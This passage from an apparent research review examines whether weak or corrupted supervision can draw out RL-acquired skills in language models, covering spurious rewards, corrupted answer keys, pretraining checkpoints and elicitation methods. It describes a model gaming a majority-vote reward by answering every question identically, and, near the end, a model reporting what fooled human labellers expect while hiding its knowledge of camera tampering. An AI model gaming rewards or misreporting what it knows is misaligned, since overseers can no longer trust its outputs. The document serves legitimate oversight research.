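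Some of the gains may come from memorised test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the models' training data, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed scores in *Spurious Rewards* by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got large gains from random rewards in some runs on newly generated arithmetic problems. The effect isn't limited to Qwen, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and other spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle.

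The result for wrong answers has held up less well. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the "wrong" answer key from the 2025 experiment and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. After they removed those, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points below one trained on correct answers, compared with 5 points in the original experiment. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

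On pass@k, the model trained on wrong answers beat its base model with a single attempt but fell up to 6.1 points below it with more attempts. The model trained on correct answers stayed ahead of both. Wrong rewards seem to have made the model more consistent at what it could already do while narrowing the range of problems it could solve, so they may be a poor way to build a new skill.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes, which are closer to the problem weak-to-strong research is meant to study. They found errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave scores 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

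By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to emphasize clipping more and to warn that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

A few of these experiments used students whose reasoning came from RL, which makes them closer to an elicitation test. Chen, Li and colleagues gave random rewards to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. QwQ-32B, which had itself been trained with RL, also improved on the AIME problems it trained on. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so both models must already have had some unused ability, which slightly favours the optimistic reading. But the experiments limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and these models reason at length, so they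 may only have learned to finish within the limit. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with RL gained little from nearly any reward.

### Corrupted answer keys in three subjects

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, by Rahman, Shen and colleagues, is the broadest test of how a model's tolerance for wrong rewards varies with its pretraining. It compares Llama 3 models with Qwen2.5 models, some of which had extra maths pretraining, in three subjects: maths, which is common in pretraining data; science, which is moderately covered; and two computer-generated graph puzzles, which are rare.

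For each model, the team kept only problems the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, and spread them as evenly as possible over that range. To corrupt the answer key, they sampled 96 responses to a problem and replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong one. The standard training set had 2,048 problems, and the team varied the share with corrupted answers from none to nearly all.

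With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, most models did about as well as with a clean answer key. The Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with 70% corrupted. Performance fell once corruption reached 50% for Qwen on the graph puzzles and for Llama in maths and science.

Qwen's tolerance is less surprising given how few examples it needs. With 70% of the key corrupted, about 614 correct answers remain. In a separate experiment with a clean key, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 after training on just eight problems. A run with 2,048 problems was 2 points behind at the same stage of training. Eight problems can't teach a model much maths, so the training must mostly have brought out ability the model already had. Similarly, training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, almost exactly the gain from random rewards in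 the 2025 experiment.

When trained on eight maths problems, Llama came close to its maximum training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. But Llama gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. Its training reward also rose almost as fast with corrupted maths answer keys as with clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers whether or not they were correct.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that separates the two kinds of learner. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its failure. In maths, though, Llama's reasoning was less faithful, meaning that it supported the final answer much less often, even when the answer was correct. When a model's reasoning doesn't support its correct answer, the reward can teach it little except the answer. On the graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen were about equally faithful, and the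 better learner stood out only when the researchers counted the different faithful approaches each model used. They based these measurements on eight problems at a time and used another language model as the judge, so the explanation is plausible but not well established.

### Rewards that come from the model itself

When no answer key exists, a model can supply its own reward. Rahman and colleagues tested two such rewards. With majority voting, the model answers each question 16 times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. With self-certainty, the reward is higher when the model is more confident about each token it writes.

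Majority-vote rewards produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in maths and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps because it had learned to give the same answer to every question, which ensured that its answers always agreed. On a question about how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Self-certainty rewards eventually made performance collapse in every setting tested.

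When a model is rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own attempts, the rewards can start out much more accurate than the majority answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. When the majority answer is wrong, most wrong attempts still don't match it, so they correctly earn nothing. This advantage shrinks as training makes the attempts more alike. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising.

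A small amount of reliable checking can help a lot. In one of the reviewed studies, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the experimenters chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Preparing Llama to learn from weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix Llama's failure by changing its training before RL. They started from the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 and continued pretraining one copy on about 52 billion tokens of maths text. They then fine-tuned the original and the further-pretrained model on the same 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. They trained all four models with RL under three kinds of weak supervision: eight training problems, an answer key with 70% of its answers corrupted, and majority voting.

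| Preparation before RL | Eight problems | 70% corrupted key | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| More pretraining, then final solutions | Little or no gain | Modest gain | Little or no gain |
| More pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

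Extra pretraining made the biggest difference with the corrupted key, where reasoning traces alone had not been enough. This is better evidence than the comparison of Qwen with Llama, because it comes from models that started out the same. The traces also made the reasoning more faithful, as the researchers had predicted.

However, the traces that helped prepare Llama to learn from weak rewards came from a model trained with true ones. DeepSeek-R1 generated them for OpenThoughts-114K, a public dataset. Pretraining therefore doesn't fully explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing reasoning written out from the benefit of seeing reasoning that RL had improved.

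### How far this supports the pessimistic reading

Pessimists can point out that Qwen lost its tolerance for wrong rewards in the subject its pretraining covered least, and that more maths pretraining helped Llama. A lower starting success rate doesn't easily explain Qwen's trouble with the graph puzzles, because the filter gave each model problems it already solved at a similar range of rates.

But the evidence about exposure is weaker than testing three subjects suggests. Qwen tolerated as much corruption in science as in maths, so within that family the pattern depends on the graph puzzles alone. The puzzle runs differed in other ways too. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the smaller ones never solved the puzzles in 16 attempts, and only 882 suitable puzzles were available for Qwen and 256 for Llama. The comparison between families is also confounded, because only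 the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned.

The type of answer may matter as well. One of the puzzles, Largest Island, asks for the size of a region in a grid, so wrong attempts probably cluster on a few whole numbers. If 40% of attempts give the most common wrong answer, a key corrupted to that answer will reward at least one attempt in 98% of groups of eight. If wrong answers are more spread out and only 5% of attempts give the most common one, the figure is 34%, and the corrupted key has no effect in the remaining groups. The same share of wrong answers in the key could therefore do much more harm on the puzzles than in maths, whatever the model saw in pretraining.

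A real supervisor would also make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues corrupted the answer key with each student's own most frequent wrong answers, which it is most likely to repeat and be rewarded for. A weaker model or a person would often give a wrong answer that the student rarely gives. *SwS* (2025) uses this difference by having a generally weaker teacher write the answer key for new problems. The student attempts each problem first, and a difficulty filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes because the student rarely reproduces them. The student still improved, although it already outperformed its teacher on most of the tests. But models trained on similar text may share many errors with each other and with people, in which case Rahman and colleagues' harsher test would be more realistic.

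The filter on training problems is the biggest limitation in comparing pretrained and RL-acquired skills. It kept only problems the student had already solved at least once in 16 attempts, so nearly all of them would count as pretrained under a sorting rule based on 1,024 attempts. The experiments show that weak rewards strengthen some pretrained skills more easily than others, but not whether weak rewards can build a skill the base model lacks.

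Removing the filter wouldn't help, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. It would be better to train the model on problems it sometimes solves and test it on harder ones it never solves. Yuan, Chen and colleagues' experiment on chaining string functions already has this structure, because practice on chains of two improved the model's performance on longer chains. Researchers could repeat it with part of the answer key corrupted and see whether performance on longer chains still improves at levels of corruption that do little harm to performance on single functions.

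## How far recovery depends on pretraining

Several experiments without RL suggest that weak supervision works best on a student that has already learned something relevant to the task. The pessimistic reading also requires the student to have learned this from human text that displays the skill. Much less evidence supports that requirement, and one experiment with image models counts against it.

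### Weak supervision at successive stages of pretraining

Yao and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on partly trained models, using published checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The students were 154 checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Their supervisors came from the same families and had about 1 billion parameters. Each student trained once on 4,000 examples labeled by its supervisor. The two tasks were to judge which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and which was less harmful.

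Students taken from the earliest pretraining checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. As pretraining went on, the students' accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off, in both families and on both tasks. For Pythia, the failures covered roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which span only about 3% of pretraining because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints most often at the start. Eleven of the 15 come from the first 512 of 143,000 training steps, and the last comes from step 4,000.

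A student that has barely learned English can't judge helpfulness, however good its labels are, so the early failures may mean there was no skill to recover. Yao and colleagues' main curves compare the student only with its supervisor. They also trained ceiling models, so they could still calculate PGR at each checkpoint and see whether it keeps rising after the ceiling has passed the supervisor. A continued rise would be much better evidence that more pretraining makes recovery easier.

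They also measured how easily a linear probe, a simple classifier, could read the relevant concept from each checkpoint. They trained the probe on correct labels, using only the activations in the model's last layer. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. It was usually a better predictor than the model's evaluation loss. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe accounted for 90% of the variation and the loss for 26%, but for OLMo on helpfulness they were almost equal, at 44% and 45%.

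These correlations are less informative than they look. Probe accuracy and student accuracy both rise early and then level off, so they would correlate even if training time were all they had in common. The paper also describes each student as a linear layer on top of a frozen model. If so, the student and the probe are both linear classifiers, the first trained on weak labels and the second on correct ones, which makes the probe very similar to the strong ceiling. A student's score can rise along with its ceiling without the student recovering a larger share of the gap.

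Fine-tuning on weak labels can make a concept easier for a linear probe to read from a model's activations. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model, while full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, many of which were wrong, and then trained the probe on correct ones, it averaged 78%, closing 60% of the gap.

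A more direct test of exposure is to add more of it and see whether recovery improves. Burns and colleagues did this by giving their reward models extra training on unlabelled conversations, which raised PGR. The conversations included the answers that raters had ranked worst, but the training ignored the rankings, so it exposed the model to such answers without indicating which ones people preferred. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so a little leakage is possible. The result agrees with the benefit that Llama got from further maths pretraining before RL.

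Exposure to a subject during pretraining probably helps recovery. But human text is full of judgments about what is helpful or harmful, so the checkpoint study provides little evidence about skills that rarely appear in text. Yao and colleagues left maths and code to future work.

### What pretraining contributes in theory

Yao and colleagues explain the early failures using a simplified learning problem. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and its correct label depends on how far the input lies along one hidden direction. The model is also a direction, so learning means turning it towards the hidden one. They assume the task is hard, meaning that a model pointing far from the hidden direction gets almost no signal about which way to turn.

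A model without pretraining starts in a random direction. With 10,000 dimensions, that direction is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to the target. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, *d*, the model makes no real progress, even with correct labels. The theory represents pretraining as finding the line along which unlabelled inputs vary most, and assumes that this line passes close to the target. The weak labels then determine which of the line's two directions the model starts in, and further training adjusts it from there.

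For models close enough to the target, Yao and colleagues prove that

$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \ge \mu D^2 - \phi D$$

Here *w* is the model, $v_*$ the target, *D* the distance between them and *L* the error measured against the weak labels. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly the task pulls the model toward the target, and $\phi$ how much the supervisor's errors distort that pull. When the left side is positive, a small training step moves the model closer to the target on average. The right side is positive whenever *D* is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so the model keeps improving until *D* is about $\phi/\mu$, below which the supervisor's errors can outweigh the pull. For three example tasks, the proof covers starting angles of only 0.6° to 6.1°, but simulations suggest that about 50° can be close enough.

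The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the target than its supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region that the proof covers. When the student matches the supervisor exactly, the weak labels have nothing to correct and the left side is zero, so a supervisor inside the region must be at most $\phi/\mu$ from the target. The bound on the student's final distance is at least $\sqrt{2}\,\phi/\mu$, so the student could end up further away than such a supervisor. If the supervisor is outside the region, pretraining had already put the student closer to the target than its supervisor, and the weak labels only had to pick the right end of the line without pulling the student away.

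This is close to the optimistic reading, though the labels matter more in the simulations. With a suitable learning rate, a student that started further from the target than its supervisor still ended up closer, unless it started with almost no alignment. Even well-prepared students slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level when training went on too long.

Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining supplies less. In their setup, it identifies a small set of *s* dimensions that contains the target direction, but the student has to find the direction itself from the weak model's output. They prove that this takes about $s^{3/2}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed them to 100, that is about 1,000 examples. Without this narrowing, any method would need at least about 10,000. The theorem only covers student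 error rates at or above the supervisor's own, so it explains how a student can learn a task from few labels, but not why it would become better at the task than its supervisor.

Neither theory requires the student's prior knowledge to come from text. Yao and colleagues' theory requires a starting point near the target, and Awano and Suzuki's requires prior knowledge of roughly where to look. In Awano and Suzuki's theory, the student also generates its own training inputs, nearly all of which must be relevant to the task. An RL-trained model might meet that condition easily because it has practised generating attempts at the task. The theories do not establish whether that practice would also help it judge solutions.

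Some theories of weak-to-strong generalization don't assume pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that starts from random weights and learns from a weaker network's labels. The student can outperform its supervisor because it can represent nonlinear features that the supervisor can't. Yao and colleagues accept such results, but argue that pretraining is what makes the effect reliable in large language models. That seems right in practice, since 4,000 labels are too few to teach a language model English. But on this account, pretraining is necessary only because the task is too hard to learn from the labels alone, and prior learning through RL could also solve that problem.

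### Abilities that the training data did not display

Burns and colleagues tested directly for pretraining leakage in their small image experiment from 2023. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The students were two image models that had never seen a category label. They had been pretrained with DINO, a method that uses unlabelled pictures to train a model to produce similar outputs for different views of the same image. The researchers froze both students, trained a linear classifier on top of each with AlexNet's labels, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

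| Student | Supervisor | After weak labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The same team typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, so recovery did not fall sharply when the student had never seen the answers, which favours the optimistic reading. The stronger student's lower PGR is only weak evidence against that reading, because the difference is about 1.8 standard errors if the errors in the scores are independent. The stronger student also gained more in absolute terms, 7.6 points compared with 4.1.

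The result is a limited guide to RL-acquired skills. DINO's training images also came from ImageNet, whose creators had collected photographs for each category. The data therefore contained the categories without their names, and the students may only have had to attach names to groups they had already formed. Freezing the students also protected what they had learned in pretraining from damage by training on weak labels, and an RL-trained student lacks this protection if all its weights are updated.

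*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, provides a language example, in which models guess the gender of a blog's author. Pretrained models are far better at this than people, so they can't have learned it from human guesses of the same quality. They probably learned it as a by-product of predicting what different people write. The paper's algorithm, which uses no outside labels, elicited this ability better than a prompt containing weak human labels did. Optimists can take this as evidence that superhuman abilities can be elicited even when nobody has displayed them. But it also suggests that labels from people, the weak supervisors in this case, were a poor way to elicit this one.

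### Chess and the size of the gap

The best early evidence for the pessimistic reading comes from the 2023 experiments on chess puzzles, in which the supervisor and student had to find the best move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

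The chess data in pretraining came only from games between players rated at least 1800, roughly the level of a good club player. These games included mistakes, while the puzzles required the best move, so the pretraining data showed good chess but not consistently the right answers. A pessimist would expect worse recovery on such a skill, particularly for large students that may have learned to play better than the players in those games.

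But other differences between the tasks could explain the result. A chess student chooses among many legal moves, while the language tasks had only two possible answers. The chess supervisor gave a single move, without the probabilities that the language supervisors gave. Chess students also trained for five passes through the data without early stopping, compared with two passes with early stopping for language students, so the chess students had more opportunity to learn their supervisor's mistakes.

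Burns and colleagues also improved recovery without changing the student's pretraining data, using a method called bootstrapping. The weak supervisor taught a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a second, larger model, which in turn labelled puzzles for the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, so at least part of the poor recovery must have come from the size gap between supervisor and student. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a large gap had not reduced PGR in the same way.

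Models trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. A weak supervisor that is right mainly on easy puzzles may also fail to improve a student on hard ones, whatever the student learned in pretraining.

The chess results therefore give only modest support to the pessimistic reading. They also show that recovery can be poor on a pretrained skill, so a low PGR on an RL-acquired skill would not be enough to show that RL caused it.

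### Methods that rely on the student's own predictions

Better methods could reduce the dependence on pretraining if they worked even when the student knew little about the task. Many of the most successful ones instead make more use of what the student already knows. In the 2023 experiments, the method that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers replaces each weak label with a mixture:

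$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\,\hat{y}_{\text{student}}$$

Here $p_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and $\hat{y}_{\text{student}}$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, *α* rose to 0.75 during training. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer is yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards yes, although the supervisor favoured no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their answers were less reliable.

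The method nearly stopped working when Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which let the student match the supervisor's labels by copying them. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the mixed targets. The students' pretraining had not changed, so relevant knowledge is not enough for recovery. Pretraining may make recovery harder when the supervisors are people, since a model trained on a huge amount of human writing should be good at predicting human mistakes.

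Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail from their 2026 experiment with AI agents also draw on the student:

| Method | What it takes from the student | PGR on chat preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe with evolutionary search | A direction in its activations, and whether its answers stay consistent when the options swap places | 0.93 |
| Corrected labels | Its preferences before training | 0.78 |
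| Overlap density | Whether examples it represents similarly have the same weak label | 0.75 |
| Confident labels first | Nothing when ordering the examples | 0.68 |
| Learnability weighting | How much its error on each example falls during training | 0.62 |

The method of correcting labels shows most clearly why the student's predictions matter. It first asks the untrained student which of two chatbot answers is better, using several prompts and both orders, and converts the replies into a probability. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer B and is right 70% of the time, while the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are

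$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.7$$

which is a probability of 63%, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student gives A only a 55% chance, the combined probability is 34% and the supervisor's label stands. A student with only slight preferences can therefore correct very few labels.

Wen and colleagues think this is why the method gained Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5 points on a helpfulness dataset, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to bring out the model's knowledge because they made it choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

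How well the agents' methods worked also depended on the subject. According to Anthropic, a second method that had done well on chat reached a PGR of 0.75 on judging mathematical solutions but made results worse on judging code. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker on code. The same pretrained model made both kinds of judgment, so this is a fairly direct example of recovery failing where the student starts out weak. We can't tell from this result whether the student had seen too little code in pretraining or needed to reason before it answered.

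Some methods depend less on the student's predictions. The agents' fourth method in the table started training with the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and still reached 0.68. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict when the weak teacher is right, using features from the teacher and a set of correctly labelled examples. The student then trains only on the labels the network rates most highly. The paper reports almost complete recovery on science and common-sense questions. But people supervising a superhuman model might have correct labels only for easier tasks, and a network trained on those might not detect the supervisors' mistakes on harder ones. The students also began as pretrained models, so these methods make the labels cleaner but don't remove the need for prior learning.

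Methods that use no labels probably depend most on pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that these methods work because the pretrained model already contains the information that labels would supply. Its theory supports starting from a pretrained model because that is the best available approximation of the process that generated the data. Outcome-based RL trains a model to earn rewards, which may make it a worse approximation of that process, so the theoretical guarantee may not hold for skills learned through RL.

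Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a simple case in which the pretrained model could not supply the criterion for judging answers. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. Their algorithm did no better than chance with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A weak supervisor could have conveyed the rule with a few labels. Labels can therefore matter even when the student has all the ability it needs, because they specify which answers count as better.

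For an RL-acquired skill, the success of many of these methods would depend on the student's accuracy before it sees any weak labels and on whether it is allowed to reason before answering. If experimenters used the label-correcting method and made the student answer without reasoning, a student that needs to reason would recover little, and the skill would appear hard to elicit. The comparison should therefore start with plain training on weak labels. Experimenters can add the more elaborate methods after measuring the student's unaided accuracy on both RL-acquired and pretrained skills, with and without reasoning.

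## Which results would favour the pessimistic reading

The pessimistic reading depends on three claims:

1. Weak supervision works today largely because human text showed the student how to do the task.
2. The skills that make future models superhuman will come largely from RL, so no human text will display them.
3. Weak labels recover less of a skill learned through RL than of a comparable skill learned in pretraining.

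Together, the three pessimistic claims imply that current results overstate how much weak labels will recover from superhuman models. The proposed comparison tests only the claim that RL-acquired skills are harder to recover, so pessimists need separate evidence for the other two.

The claim about human text has some support. Yao and colleagues found that students begin to beat their supervisors only as pretraining progresses. However, the image models in the 2023 experiments recovered a similar share without ever having seen a category label. Burns and colleagues conjectured that exposure in pretraining helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts work best on tasks that the model predicts are likely to appear in text. With their largest students, a prompt containing five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels. If the conjecture is right,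 prompting should fall behind fine-tuning on RL-acquired skills. An experimenter could test this alongside the main comparison with little extra work, but prompting may also fall behind because RL makes a model worse at following examples in a prompt for unrelated reasons.

Nobody can yet say how much of a superhuman model's ability will come from RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL on partly pretrained models widened the range of maths problems they could solve, but did so reliably only when their size and pretraining data had already given them enough latent ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, argues that small amounts of RL mostly bring out a character the base model already contains, and that current models are still largely at that stage. It predicts that much more RL on long tasks would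 create something new, though it is more about models' goals than their skills. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports that better pretraining is also making models much smarter, even when they write out no reasoning. Pretraining may therefore give models some superhuman skills that no text displayed, as it did for those that guessed a blogger's gender better than people can. The comparison would not cover such skills.

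### What each outcome would mean

| Test | Result | What it favours | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation, matched skills | Clearly lower recovery on RL-acquired skills | Pessimism | Weak training damaged the skill |
| Elicitation, matched skills | Equal recovery | Optimism, by removing one support for pessimism | The "RL-acquired" skills were rare pretrained ones |
| Elicitation, matched skills | Higher recovery on RL-acquired skills | Optimism, and the idea that RL makes a skill easier to reach | The RL-trained student reasoned more before answering |
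| Replacement | High recovery | Neither | The base model already had the skill |
| Replacement | Low recovery | Neither | The base model succeeded too rarely to earn useful rewards |

Higher recovery on RL-acquired skills than on pretrained ones would be the strongest evidence against the pessimistic reading, and it is plausible. A base model may use a pretrained skill in one attempt out of a hundred, while RL can make a skill the model's usual way of working. If weak labels bring out whatever is most prominent in a model, they could bring out a heavily practised skill more easily than one the model learned incidentally from text.

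High recovery in a replacement test may only mean that the weak rewards made an existing skill more frequent. Even if 1,024 failed attempts had ruled out all but the rarest existing skills, the result would show that weak supervision can build a skill, not that it can elicit one that true rewards have built.

The two tests are more informative together. Suppose recovery is low in the replacement test but equal on both kinds of skill in the elicitation test. Weak supervisors then can't build the skill, but they can direct it once the model has it, much as the optimistic reading predicts. Developers would still need true rewards to create the skill.

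### How far one result should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone starts with even odds on the claim that RL-acquired skills are harder to recover, meaning that it holds for capable models in general and not just for the skills in one experiment. Call this claim pessimism, and its denial optimism. Assume that an elicitation test has a 0.8 probability of finding lower recovery on RL-acquired skills if pessimism is true, and 0.3 if optimism is true. (These numbers are assumptions for illustration, not estimates from data.) The probability under optimism isn't zero because the tested skills might be unusual, or the experimenters might have matched them badly. If the test finds lower recovery, Bayes' rule gives

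$$P(\text{pessimism} \mid \text{lower}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

We assume that equal or higher recovery has a probability of 0.2 under the pessimistic reading and 0.7 under the optimistic one. By the same calculation, observing this result would lower the probability of the pessimistic reading to about 22%.

The quality of the design affects how much a result should count. A loose comparison of natural skills could easily find lower recovery even if optimism is true, whereas the crossed experiment removes most of the other differences between the skills. The figures below keep the probability of lower recovery under pessimism at 0.8 and vary only the assumed probability under optimism:

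| Design | Probability of lower recovery under optimism | Pessimism after lower recovery | Pessimism after equal recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely matched natural skills | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| Well-matched skills | 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| Crossed experiment | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |

These calculations assume that the experimenter can tell lower recovery from equal recovery, which takes a large test. Suppose any real shortfall in recovery is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.20 above the weak supervisor. With 1,000 test items per skill, the experimenter has about a 12% chance of detecting the shortfall, so finding no significant difference would lower the probability of the pessimistic reading only from 50% to 49%. With 12,000 items per skill, the chance of detection rises to 80%, and the same finding would lower that probability to 32%. An experimenter should therefore decide what shortfall would matter,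 perhaps 0.10, and show that the confidence interval excludes it before calling recovery equal.

Lower recovery would not establish the rest of the pessimistic argument. Someone who assigns a 70% probability to each of the other two claims, and treats them as independent, can assign the whole argument at most 49%, however convincing the experiment is. After the 73% result, that probability would be about 36%. Weak supervision could still fail on superhuman models for reasons outside this argument, such as the size of the gap between supervisor and student.

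### Skills that people can still check

Researchers can currently test only what is within human ability. A patient person could work through the rewriting puzzles and logical circuits, and people can read most of what current models produce. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment work, calls today's work alignment "on easy mode" for this reason. An optimist or a pessimist could therefore dismiss an unwelcome result as irrelevant to superhuman models.

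Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offers a partial answer by separating how hard a task is from how hard it is to check. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as making advanced AI safe, but people have worked far more on cryptography and can evaluate the results better. Ansh proposes training models with good supervision on hard tasks like these, then relying on what they learn to carry over to a similar field where checking is harder. Researchers can also test their supervision methods in a checkable field by hiding the correct answers and later comparing the results against them. They can do this with the model they plan to deploy, so they don't have to extrapolate from a weaker one.

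Researchers could improve the comparison in the same way, by choosing a field where RL has taken a model past the best human performance and a program can still verify the result, such as making software run faster. They could then train the model on weak labels to judge whether a proposed change is sound. Ansh expects models to transfer what they learn from cryptography to another part of computer science more easily than to population ethics.

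Even with harder tasks, equal recovery would be weaker evidence against the pessimistic reading if all the RL-acquired skills were composed from simpler ones. A pessimist could reply that every step had already appeared in human text and RL had only joined them together. Equal recovery on skills with no known components would be much harder to explain this way, but nobody has yet produced a clear example of such a skill.

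### Judgments that no reward can check

People most need weak supervision where outcome-based RL has no result to check, for example in judging whether a plan is safe or whether a program does what the user meant. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly distinguishes experiments that aim to raise a number from conceptual research, whose results people evaluate mainly by thinking about them.

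An optimist could argue that the comparison tests the wrong skills. If RL mainly improves skills that people can check, people can keep training those skills with true rewards. The skills that need weak labels, such as recognising what a user wants, would still come from pretraining, where recovery is already fairly good. *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after much of a year's research, and guesses that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning. If that is right, RL on reasoning may not have changed the pretrained skills much.

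But a judgment about safety often depends on understanding work that only an RL-acquired skill could produce. To decide whether a strange new program is safe, a model has to know how the program works and what "safe" means to people, which it probably learned from text. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human writing currently connects these two kinds of knowledge, since people who write proofs also explain them in ordinary language. There will be fewer such explanations for work beyond what humans can do, so training will have to rely more on preference labels. The elicitation test covers this case if RL rewarded only the solution and the weak labels concern something else about it, such as whether every step is valid.

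Safety judgments can be hard to elicit even when the work being judged is not superhuman. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a task of ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Methods without labels did poorly even when half the training examples were malicious, partly because irrelevant features such as answer length stood out. Performance often fell further when nearly all the examples were safe, as they would be in practice. Good recovery on both kinds of skill in a comparison using balanced puzzles could therefore be weak evidence of how well recovery works when dangers are rare.

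### Copying human errors

A student model might represent the right answer internally and still output the one its supervisor would give. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem using a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans lead to footage that looks fine only because someone has tampered with the cameras. The model's internal prediction may include the tampering, and the aim is to get the model to report it.

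Suppose people watch footage and train the model to answer questions about what happened, using their own answers as labels. The model could learn to report what it has worked out, or to predict what a person watching the footage would say. Where people were fooled and gave wrong labels, predicting their answers scores better, so training favours it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that removing every mistake from the labels would only make the two strategies score equally well.

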